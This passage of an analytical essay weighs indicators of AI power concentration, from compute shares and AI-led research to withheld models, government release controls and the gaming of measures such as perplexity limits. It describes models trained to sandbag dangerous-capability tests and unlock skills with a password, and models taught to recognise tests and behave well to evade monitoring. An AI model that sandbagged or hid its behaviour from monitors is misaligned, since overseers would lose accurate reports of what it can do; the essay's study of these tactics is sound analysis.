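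A government can regulate or seize the data centres on its territory, so the American share is relevant to the state scenario. But it measures how much power a faction would gain by capturing the American government, which would be the same whether or not a faction was trying to do so. A better sign of an attempt would be officials using emergency powers to decide who gets compute.

### AI's share of AI research

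A runaway lead would probably begin with AI doing a large part of one developer's research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models, under human supervision, had led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It got these figures by having its own models rate the work.

This method makes the figure hard to compare with anything else. Deciding whether Claude led a project takes judgement, for example when a researcher chose the question and Claude did everything after that. A newer model might also rate the same project differently from an older one, which would change the figure even if the work had not changed. Anthropic could test for this by asking people, or a rival's model, to rate a sample of projects without seeing Claude's ratings.

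Even if 26% is accurate, its effect on the speed of research may be modest. Suppose that Anthropic's staff do as much research as before, and that Claude's share comes on top of this. The total is then

1 / (1 − AI share)

times what the staff would do alone. At 26% that is 1.35 times, at 50% it is 2 times, and at 90% it is 10 times. The formula treats all research as equally valuable and ignores limits on compute, but it shows why the same increase in share matters much more later on. Going from 0% to 10% adds about a tenth to the total, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it.

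Two readings are also too few to establish a trend, because they fit very different forecasts equally well. If the share rises by another 25 percentage points in the six months after August, it will be 51% in February 2027. If instead the odds that Claude leads a given piece of work again grow about 35-fold, the share will be 92%.

*Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently been doubling about every month. But this measures how much AI the researchers use, so an agent that fails at a task ten times adds more to the total than one that succeeds at the first attempt.

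People can also read a high AI share in opposite ways. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the 26% in a list of nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic is as cautious as it claims to be, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). On this view, Anthropic is already building the feedback loop that could put it too far ahead for others to catch up. But if anyone can pay to use AI systems that do research, those systems might help weaker developers most, because such developers have a harder time finding skilled people. Publishing the figure is also slight evidence against hoarding, since a company that wanted a secret lead would have good reason not to publish it.

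Rapid automation seems likely in every scenario where AI becomes powerful enough for the question to matter. Probabilities of 0.6 (dispersed), 0.75 (company) and 0.7 (state) would give likelihood ratios of about 1.25 and 1.2 relative to the dispersed scenario. Differences between developers would be more informative than the level at any one of them. If Anthropic's AI share reached 80% while its rivals' remained at 30%, and its capability lead was also growing, the company scenario would become much more probable. If all of them reached 80% together, that probability might hardly change.

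### Models that developers keep back

The open-closed gap leaves out unreleased models, so it can understate how far open-weight models are behind. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had finished a model of its Mythos class by February. Anthropic shared it only with a few partners, who used it to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. The company released two models of that class to the public on 9 June, after developing safeguards against misuse (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, 2026). Open-weight models were about four months behind the best public models at around that time, so they may have been about eight months behind what Anthropic had internally.

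Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing the frontier to safety projects. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

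The innocent explanation for the wait is caution, since a model that is good at hacking can do great damage if criminals get it before defenders are ready. Waiting four months is costly when rivals release new models every few weeks, and Amodei presents such choices as sacrifices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

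The suspicious explanation is hoarding, in which a developer keeps its best model for itself and a few chosen partners. Anthropic described the temptation in June, when it warned that training runs are easy to conceal and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, as Quartz (2026) reported. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says of an earlier call for a coordinated slowdown that he thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to continue at full speed.

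This argument is about the owner's motives, which don't affect how much power a withheld model gives the owner. A cautious company with a four-month private lead still has the lead, and it might later get a less cautious chief executive. Who may use the model in the meantime matters more than the motive. If the company's researchers use it to build its successor, keeping it from the public slows everyone except the company.

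For this reason, one of Anthropic's less conspicuous commitments may be more informative than its delay in pretraining. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to do research on more capable ones. Lifland (2026) describes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both measures. In the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continued. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei has suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would postpone full automation by about two months.

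Governments can also be the reason a model stays private, as scaling01 suggested about OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei has defended Anthropic's refusal to serve firms under Chinese control. An observer could see that refusal as a private company deciding who may use frontier AI, or as a company doing what its government wants.

A pause in general release might have a probability of 0.5 in the dispersed scenario, 0.65 in the company scenario and 0.7 in the state scenario, which gives ratios of 1.3 and 1.4 relative to the dispersed scenario. The best observation to pair with it would be a record of who used the withheld model and for what, kept by someone the developer can't dismiss. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. If they can publish what they find, they also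 provide a check on the company.

### Government control over releases

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the American government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* adds that the government would have a say in which "trusted partners" received a model early. The order ruled out any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two top models. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

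The withdrawal is evidence against the company scenario, because a dominant company would not have had to withdraw its best products three days after launch. But it is also evidence for the state scenario, because a few officials decided what the public could use. Suppose that the chance of a government forcing a leading developer to withdraw a model within a year is 25% in the dispersed scenario, 10% in the company scenario and 50% in the state scenario. With the same priors as in the example of the laboratory merger, the results are:

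| Scenario | Before the withdrawal | Probability of a withdrawal | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed | 70% | 0.25 | 71% |
| Company | 20% | 0.10 | 8% |
| State | 10% | 0.50 | 20% |

The withdrawal doubles the probability of the state scenario and more than halves that of the company scenario, but the total probability of power concentration falls only from 30% to 29%.

The innocent explanation is that the government was protecting the public, as AI developers have themselves asked it to do. Two days before the withdrawal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's view that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they are not safe enough. In November he proposed that the government should be able to stop even the internal use of a dangerous model, but only through a well-defined administrative process,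 so that officials could not make arbitrary decisions in secret. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own products. But he doubts that any process could avoid contested judgement calls, since the science of assessing AI risks is too immature.

It therefore also helps to check whether the process is open, and the evidence so far is discouraging. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information on the framework in early November. Some secrecy has an innocent explanation, because developers could train models to pass published test questions, and criminals might learn from them which dangerous abilities to look for. But this doesn't justify hiding who makes the decisions, what standard they apply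 or how a company can appeal.

Suppose the refusal had a 30% chance in the dispersed and company scenarios and a 50% chance in the state scenario, whether or not a withdrawal had occurred. Observing the refusal would then raise the probability of the state scenario from 20% to about 30% and lower that of the dispersed scenario from 71% to 63%.

How a restriction ends is informative too. A court order requiring the government to let Anthropic restore its models would have been good evidence of a working check on the government. If the department that imposed a ban lifts it after private talks with the company, the company may have learned mainly to stay on good terms with officials. It would also help to know whether the government treats similar models from different companies alike. A government that restricted only its critics' models would be using safety rules to gain political power.

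### Market shares and switching

In an ordinary market, a dominant company can raise prices or impose conditions because customers have no alternative. Revenue is the usual measure of dominance, and by this measure American developers are far ahead. Epoch AI reports in *Leading AI companies* that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much people use open-weight models because anyone can download them without paying. If, for example, open-weight models did 30% of the world's AI work and earned a tenth as much per task as closed ones, their share of revenue would be about 4% (0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70)). Accounting differences also distort revenue comparisons between closed developers. When a customer spent $100 on an OpenAI model through Microsoft before 2026, OpenAI recorded $20 as revenue. When a customer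 buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full amount as revenue and counts the cloud company's cut as an expense.

Fast revenue growth is also ambiguous. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If this growth continues, Anthropic could soon have most of the market. But it was well behind OpenAI not long ago, so another challenger may be able to catch up just as quickly. The ratio for the company scenario is therefore only slightly above 1.

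How easily customers can leave is a more useful indicator. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies like these have an alternative if an American developer raises its prices, and the Chinese developer cannot switch off copies they have already downloaded.

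The chairs read the same fact as a sign of dependence. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. If they are right, customers who escape one supplier may become tied to another, though they would depend on it for future versions, not for the copies they already have. The chairs also recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban could protect the government from sabotage, but it would leave federal contractors with fewer alternatives to the large American developers.

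On balance, wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models is mild evidence against concentration. If the probability of seeing such adoption were 0.6 when power is dispersed, 0.35 when it is concentrated in a company and 0.45 when it is concentrated in a state, the likelihood ratios relative to dispersal would be about 0.6 for a company and 0.75 for a state. Some of that adoption might disappear if the models turned out to rely on distillation.

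The most convincing evidence would come from customers who had to switch. Observers could measure how many customers leave a supplier after a large price rise, how long switching takes and how much quality they lose. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June was a poor test because the models had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built anything important on them.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

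Because each indicator is weak, combining them into one number is appealing. In 2025 a group of academic researchers proposed an AI Power Disparity Index to do this. They hoped it would influence policy as the Human Development Index has, by making a complicated subject easy to follow from year to year.

The index uses the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that power is a relation between two actors. For each pair, it would describe A's power over B in several dimensions:

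- A's bases, meaning resources such as money, data and chips
- the means by which A can use them, such as passing a law or funding research
- the scope, meaning which of B's actions A can affect
- the degree to which A can change the probability of each action
- the costs to both sides

The degree can be written as

degree = P(B acts | A intervenes) − P(B acts | A does not intervene)

For example, if the chance that a developer withdraws a model rises from 5% to 95% when the government orders it to, the degree of the government's power over the developer is 0.9. This degree is closer to the definition of power concentration than a chip count is, because it measures whether one actor can make another comply. The switching costs that AI customers face are one example of the cost of refusing to comply.

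So far the index is only a plan. Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society would choose its indicators through the Delphi method. In this method, participants answer several rounds of anonymous surveys and see a summary of the group's answers after each round. Until the indicators are chosen, the index has no readings, and nobody can estimate a likelihood ratio for it.

The index's proposed categories would also need to change before it could separate the three scenarios. The initial four groups are academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. If the technology sector gained power over the others, the index would change in the same way whether the sector contained six competing developers or one. The index would also not show a president's gains over the courts and the legislature, because it would treat government as a single group. The designers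 acknowledge that the groups are not uniform and suggest that the final version could divide them.

Averaging can also hide a high score on one indicator. Suppose an index scores five indicators from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more concentrated control. A country that scores 50 on all five averages 50. So does a country that scores 90 on state control and 40 on the other four, although its government may be close to unchecked power. The choice of weights can decide which of two countries looks worse. Suppose an index uses only compute concentration and state control, and one country scores 80 and 20 on them while another scores 50 and 60. Equal weights make the second country look worse, by 55 to 50. Giving compute 70% of the weight makes the first look worse, by 62 to 53.

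Better weights would not solve this, because estimating the probabilities of three scenarios requires two independent ratios, such as company to dispersed and state to dispersed, and a single number can't represent both. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models lowers one ratio and raises the other, so any average must either let the two changes offset each other or ignore one of them. The designers warn that the dimensions may not be comparable, and they would also publish a profile of each actor and separate scores for each pair, which partly avoids the problem. Those detailed scores would be more useful than a headline figure for estimating the scenarios.

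### Rough likelihood ratios

The ranges in the table are judgements, not measurements. Each range compares one scenario with the dispersed scenario and considers a single reading on its own. Multiplying the ranges together would overstate the evidence, because several of the readings share causes.

Of the readings observed so far, those about government control separate the scenarios best. Forcing a company to withdraw a product requires the kind of power the state scenario describes, whereas large shares of compute or revenue are common in industries with high fixed costs. Still, none of the ratio ranges for these readings goes above 3. The last row has much higher ratios, but it describes a situation that has not occurred.

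| Reading | Company relative to dispersed | State relative to dispersed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five American companies own 71% of AI compute (end of 2025) | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.3 | Data centres are so expensive that large owners are likely in every scenario, and many of them rent to rivals |
| The United States gets 78% of new AI compute (first half of 2026) | 1 to 1.3 | 1 to 2 | One government has legal power over most new chips, but courts may still restrain it |
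| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research (August 2026) | 1 to 1.6 | 1 to 1.4 | Automation is likely in every scenario, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models (November 2026) | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | Caution, hoarding and fear of the government could all lead to a pause |
| The government forces Anthropic to withdraw two models (June 2026) | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.5 to 3 | A dominant company could probably have resisted, but a government with working checks might also act against a dangerous model |
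| The government withholds information on its testing framework (November 2026) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 2.5 | Security justifies hiding test questions, but not the rules for decisions and appeals |
| Six leading Chinese companies earn 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined (October 2026) | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.2 | Revenue leaves out most use of free downloads |
| American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models (November 2026) | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | Customers have an alternative, although a ban could remove it |
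| Two developers use 80% of the world's AI compute (hypothetical) | 3 to 10 | 1.5 to 5 | Independent rivals would have too little compute to keep up, and a government could control the frontier through two companies |

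## How observed actors can shape the indicators

Companies and governments know that outsiders are watching them, and they can often change an indicator's reading without changing how much power they hold. For example, a developer can tune a model to a well-known test, and a government can restrict releases through private phone calls that nobody counts. This makes an indicator less diagnostic, and we can calculate by how much.

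### Gaming as a change in likelihoods

Suppose, for illustration, that a reassuring sign such as a clean audit has a probability of 0.9 if power stays dispersed and 0.2 if it concentrates. The likelihood ratio is 4.5 in favour of dispersal. Now suppose that an actor who is concentrating power fakes the sign in half the cases where it would otherwise be absent. The probability of seeing it if power concentrates becomes

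0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

and the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The table shows the effect of other rates of faking on someone who began with a 20% probability of concentration.

| Share of absent signs that the actor fakes | Probability of the sign if power concentrates | Likelihood ratio (dispersed to concentrating) | Probability of concentration after seeing the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 4.5 | 5% |
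| 10% | 0.28 | 3.2 | 7% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 87.5% | 0.90 | 1 | 20% |
| All | 1.00 | 0.9 | 22% |

In the last row, passing an audit is slightly suspicious, because honest developers sometimes fail and a perfect faker never does. An observer can use the table without knowing which signs are fake. If the actor is equally likely to fake always or never, the result is the same 0.6 as when it fakes half the time.

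Faking weakens bad news less than good news as evidence. If actors fake half of absent signs, a failed audit has a probability of 0.4 if power concentrates and 0.1 if it doesn't. It is still four times as likely under concentration, compared with eight times without faking.

A sign that is hard to fake stays informative because fewer actors will fake it, but it has to be harder to produce for an actor with something to hide than for an honest one. A $50 million audit fee would deter small honest developers but barely affect a rich company that wanted to dominate. By contrast, a developer that lets outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their findings gives up some privacy if it is honest, but has to deceive well-informed people every day if it is not. A public promise to share power is weak evidence because both kinds of developer can easily make one.

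Some signs are hard to fake because producing them requires doing what they indicate. A developer that publishes a model's weights, for example, gives its rivals that model. But it can publish its second-best model and call it the best, so outsiders also need to know what it has kept back.

### Four ways to change a reading

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model's test score tracks its general ability reasonably well while developers are trying to build better models. Once the score brings in customers and investors, developers have a reason to look for the easiest way to raise it, which may do little to improve the model's general ability.

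The company Arena ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation. The version that people could download did much worse when Arena tested it (TechCrunch, *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark*, 2025). In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this kind of tuning by training a small model on a mix in which 70% of the data came from Arena. Its win rate on a test similar to Arena's rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a general-knowledge test did not improve.

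Developers are still under pressure to optimise for benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that researchers have found test material from many widely used benchmarks in training data. Lambert argues in Interconnects that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American closed developers do, because a reputation for keeping up helps them raise money and win users. He also finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. If he is right, gaming benchmarks can more easily make the gap between open and closed models look too small than too large, which would make power look more dispersed than it is.

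Developers can also choose which results to disclose. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher than others by luck. If scores varied around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points (an illustrative figure), the highest of the 27 would be about 20 points too high on average. Arena disputed parts of the analysis and denied that it was unfair for some developers to submit more models than others. But even if the rules were fair to rival developers, the published score could still overstate how good the model was.

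A developer can mislead outsiders by withholding information, even if it says nothing false. Outsiders often use training compute to judge how far ahead a developer is, and Anthropic had not published its figures. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said that people tended to overestimate how much compute the models had used.

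Silence from a developer is stronger evidence that power is concentrating when other developers usually publish. Sarma and colleagues expect laboratories to be reluctant to share measures of how far AI has automated their research, for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. If 90% of developers would stay silent when power is dispersed and 95% when it is concentrating, silence has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. If publishing were normal, and those figures were 20% and 60%, the ratio would be 3. All four percentages are illustrative.

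An actor can also move the activity to a place where nobody measures it. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases of Hard Drives Abroad*, in The Wall Street Journal (2025), describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data in their luggage. They planned to build a model there on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. Counts of the chips in China, or of the chips that Chinese companies own, would miss this work, even though the engineers were trying to avoid export controls and not the counts.

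### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability limits

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about a measure that developers might have strong reasons to game. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Readings within the limits would reassure outsiders that no developer was racing ahead, so a developer that was racing ahead would want to fake its reading.

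Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. It is calculated from the pretraining loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(next token | earlier tokens)

perplexity = exp(loss)

where N is the number of tokens in the test text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, so a limit would set a level that the figure may not fall below.

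OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Someone who watched only this figure would have missed most of what OpenAI gained from reasoning models.

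On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed perplexity as a shared measure. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

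| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that developers could game the measure with almost no effort by making a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

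A less obvious version would be enough to get around a limit. Suppose that one token in a thousand is of some rare kind, and that a developer trains its model to give such tokens a probability of one in a trillion instead of one half. The loss rises by

0.001 × ln(0.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.027

If OpenAI's figures are in the same units, this would cancel GPT-4.5's advantage over o3. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice egregious gaming by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Gaming would be harder to identify if a developer changed how it divides text into tokens, or trained for something other than predicting the next token, because it could have good technical reasons for doing so.

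The third objection is that a limit on pretraining loss would push developers to make progress through more reinforcement learning, where the limit doesn't apply. Kaplan considers this the riskier kind of training, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's Epoch score from its perplexity and release date. At constant perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. The ratio is 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of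 progress. It might slow progress less, since developers would presumably work harder on improvements that the limit didn't restrict.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the recent acceleration in OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of testing on code, since newer models train more on code. Ivanov's data make this less likely, because he got much the same result among the open-weight models whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. OpenAI's models may differ, however.

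Kaplan suggested tracking loss along with three other measures. Each would miss something even if every developer were honest, and a dishonest developer could lower each reading.

| Measure | What it would miss | How a developer could lower the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Gains from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning | Make the model bad at predicting a few rare tokens |
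| Capability score after training | Skills that the tests don't cover | Train the model to fail chosen questions |
| Ability to evade monitoring | Methods of evasion that testers haven't thought of | Teach the model to recognise the test and behave well |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Gains that come long after the work that produced them | Classify AI-led projects as led by people |

Kaplan argues convincingly that loss is inadequate by itself, and Pachocki had already conceded much of this, listing advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing laboratories among the problems with his own proposal. But Kaplan's objections don't show that a limit on loss would be useless. Larsen and colleagues would still support one if a reasonable third party applied it, and would add limits on research into better training methods. Without those research limits, a developer could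 collect improvements for a year while obeying the limit on loss, then use them all at once. During that year, its measured loss would stay flat while its potential lead grew.

### Objective indicators and expert judgement

Political scientists have had a similar argument about democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders gradually weaken the institutions that constrain them. Most evidence that the world is becoming less democratic comes from expert ratings. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) looked instead at facts that any two observers would record the same way, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are in prison. Overall, it found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

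The research project V-Dem, which combines ratings from thousands of experts, is much more pessimistic. Its *Democracy Report 2023* estimated that the average person's level of democracy in 2022 was back to where it had been in 1986, and counted 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic. Part of the contrast arises because V-Dem weights the figure for the average person by population, so India, whose rating has fallen considerably, counts hundreds of times as much as a small country.

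Little and Meng consider two explanations for the remaining disagreement. Experts may have become harsher as they read more about backsliding, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in objective data. They can't rule out the second, but they argue that existing evidence doesn't justify believing in a major decline that only expert judgement can detect.

*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) defends the expert ratings. Several of its authors help run V-Dem, so they have a stake in the answer. They reply that objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means, and that incumbents can weaken democracy in ways those indicators miss. Hungary's 2014 election illustrates this. The ruling party, Fidesz, had rewritten the electoral law, and it won two thirds of the seats with about 45%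 of the party-list vote. A record of vote shares would show an ordinary competitive election. Knutsen and colleagues also checked V-Dem's data and found little evidence that its experts had become more biased over time.

Not all objective indicators are reassuring. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 232 journalists in prison in 2012 and 363 in 2022. However, many of them were in countries such as China and Iran that were not democracies to begin with, so the increase is better evidence of repression than of democratic backsliding.

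In the gaming model, flat objective indicators are the reassuring sign, and the two sides disagree about how often backsliding leaders manage to keep those indicators flat. Little and Meng's data are strong evidence against backsliding if leaders rarely manage this, but should hardly change anyone's mind if they usually do.

In the state scenario, an observer could count how often a government obeys court orders to release an AI model or open its surveillance systems to inspection. But a government that appoints friendly judges will receive fewer such orders and can obey all of them. An expert would notice the appointments, although the expert's standards might drift. V-Dem partly addresses this by asking experts to rate short descriptions of invented countries, so that it can compare how strict they are. Repeating the same descriptions each year would also show whether an expert was becoming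 stricter. Anthropic could similarly check the Claude models that rate Claude's share of Anthropic's research by giving each new model the same old projects to rate.

### Defences and what gets past them

| Defence | Main cost | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | Satellite images, site visits and analysts | What the chips are doing, and small or rented sites |
| Private tests | A steady supply of new questions, and secrecy that outsiders must trust | Deliberately poor performance, leaked questions and models that nobody submits |
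| Mandatory reports | Staff time, lost trade secrets and a regulator able to check | Anything outside the legal definitions, and lies that nobody audits |
| Whistleblowers | Little public money, but great personal risk | Secrets shared by a few loyal people |
| Independent cross-checks | Several teams with different data | Errors or fakes that affect all the sources |

Large data centres are hard to hide from physical measurement because they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, published thermal images that showed at least 33 of them giving off heat. The city's mayor had said only 15 were in use. But the images could not show what xAI was training. Physical measurement also becomes less useful as developers learn to train strong models with less compute, which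 McCandlish's disclosure suggests Anthropic has done.

Private tests are a good defence against developers who tune their models to public questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that get new questions every month and question sets that testers keep under strict control. How private a test is also depends on who owns the questions. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them, apart from a set that Epoch held back. Private tests are a much weaker defence when a developer wants a low score, for instance to stay under a capability limit, because a model trained to hide its skills would fail new questions as easily as old ones. Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Sandbagging* that developers can train models to do badly on tests of dangerous skills while keeping their general abilities,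 and to reveal the hidden skills when given a password.

Mandatory reporting laws require developers to disclose information, but only about what the law defines. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If most of 2026's Claude models were below that threshold, as McCandlish disclosed, a list of models above it would omit some of the most capable in the world, even if no one had gamed the law. The law also counts compute from later training, which may put some of these models above the threshold.

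Whistleblowers can reveal intentions, which satellite images cannot show, but companies can deter them with the threat of financial loss. Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing an agreement not to criticise it and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story came out. Legal protection helps, but whistleblowing may become less effective when it is most needed. If AI systems take over the work of researchers and officials, fewer people will know what is happening, and the systems may not report it.

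A measurement that the observed company can't influence is a much better cross-check on the company's report than a second report from the same company. Take two reassuring signs with the illustrative probabilities used earlier, 0.9 if power is dispersed and 0.2 if it is concentrating, and assume that they are otherwise independent. If an actor fakes both signs together half the time when power is concentrating, both appear with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.52. They are then 0.81 / 0.52, or about 1.6, times as likely when power is dispersed as when it is concentrating, compared with 1.5 times for one sign alone. If the actor can fake only the first sign, the probability of seeing both when power is concentrating falls to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the ratio rises to about 6.8.

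Embedded auditors combine several of these defences, since they can check reports against internal records and test models that outsiders can't reach. According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes that they verify developers' figures. But they might still see only the projects the company shows them.

### Publishing an indicator can also deter

The risk of gaming is a reason to keep indicators secret, but people may also behave better when they know that others are watching. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) found that countries became more likely to outlaw human trafficking because the American government monitored their efforts against it and graded them each year. Publishing indicators can also lead to tampering. Governments changed their regulations to rise in the World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings, but the Bank ended the series in 2021 after investigators found that staff had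 altered data under pressure, including data for China.

At least one AI developer has already published data in response to a competitor's disclosure. After OpenAI released its loss figures, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and within two weeks Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, which he described as a response in kind. According to 机器之心, the chart included three unreleased models, and the newest, from November, was well ahead of Anthropic's best public model. Outsiders therefore learned something about Anthropic's private lead that no public benchmark could have shown.

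Publishing an indicator can deter some bad actors and lead others to game it. Suppose publication lowers the chance of concentration from 20% to 15%, but the remaining bad actors fake the reassuring sign in half the cases where it would otherwise be absent. Someone who sees the sign should then put the chance of concentration at about 11%, compared with 5% if the indicator had stayed secret and nobody had faked it. The danger is smaller, but observers are less able to tell whether they are safe. Publishing the results while keeping the test questions and inspection dates secret might preserve most of the deterrence and make faking harder, although the public would then have to trust whoever runs the tests.

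## Lead times and indicators that arrive too late

Even an accurate indicator that nobody has gamed can come too late. A sign that a company or government is gaining unchecked power is useful only if people notice it, believe it and act on it before the power becomes too hard to take back.

### From a change to a response

Each step between a change and a response takes time. The table follows a company whose AI begins to speed up its own research.

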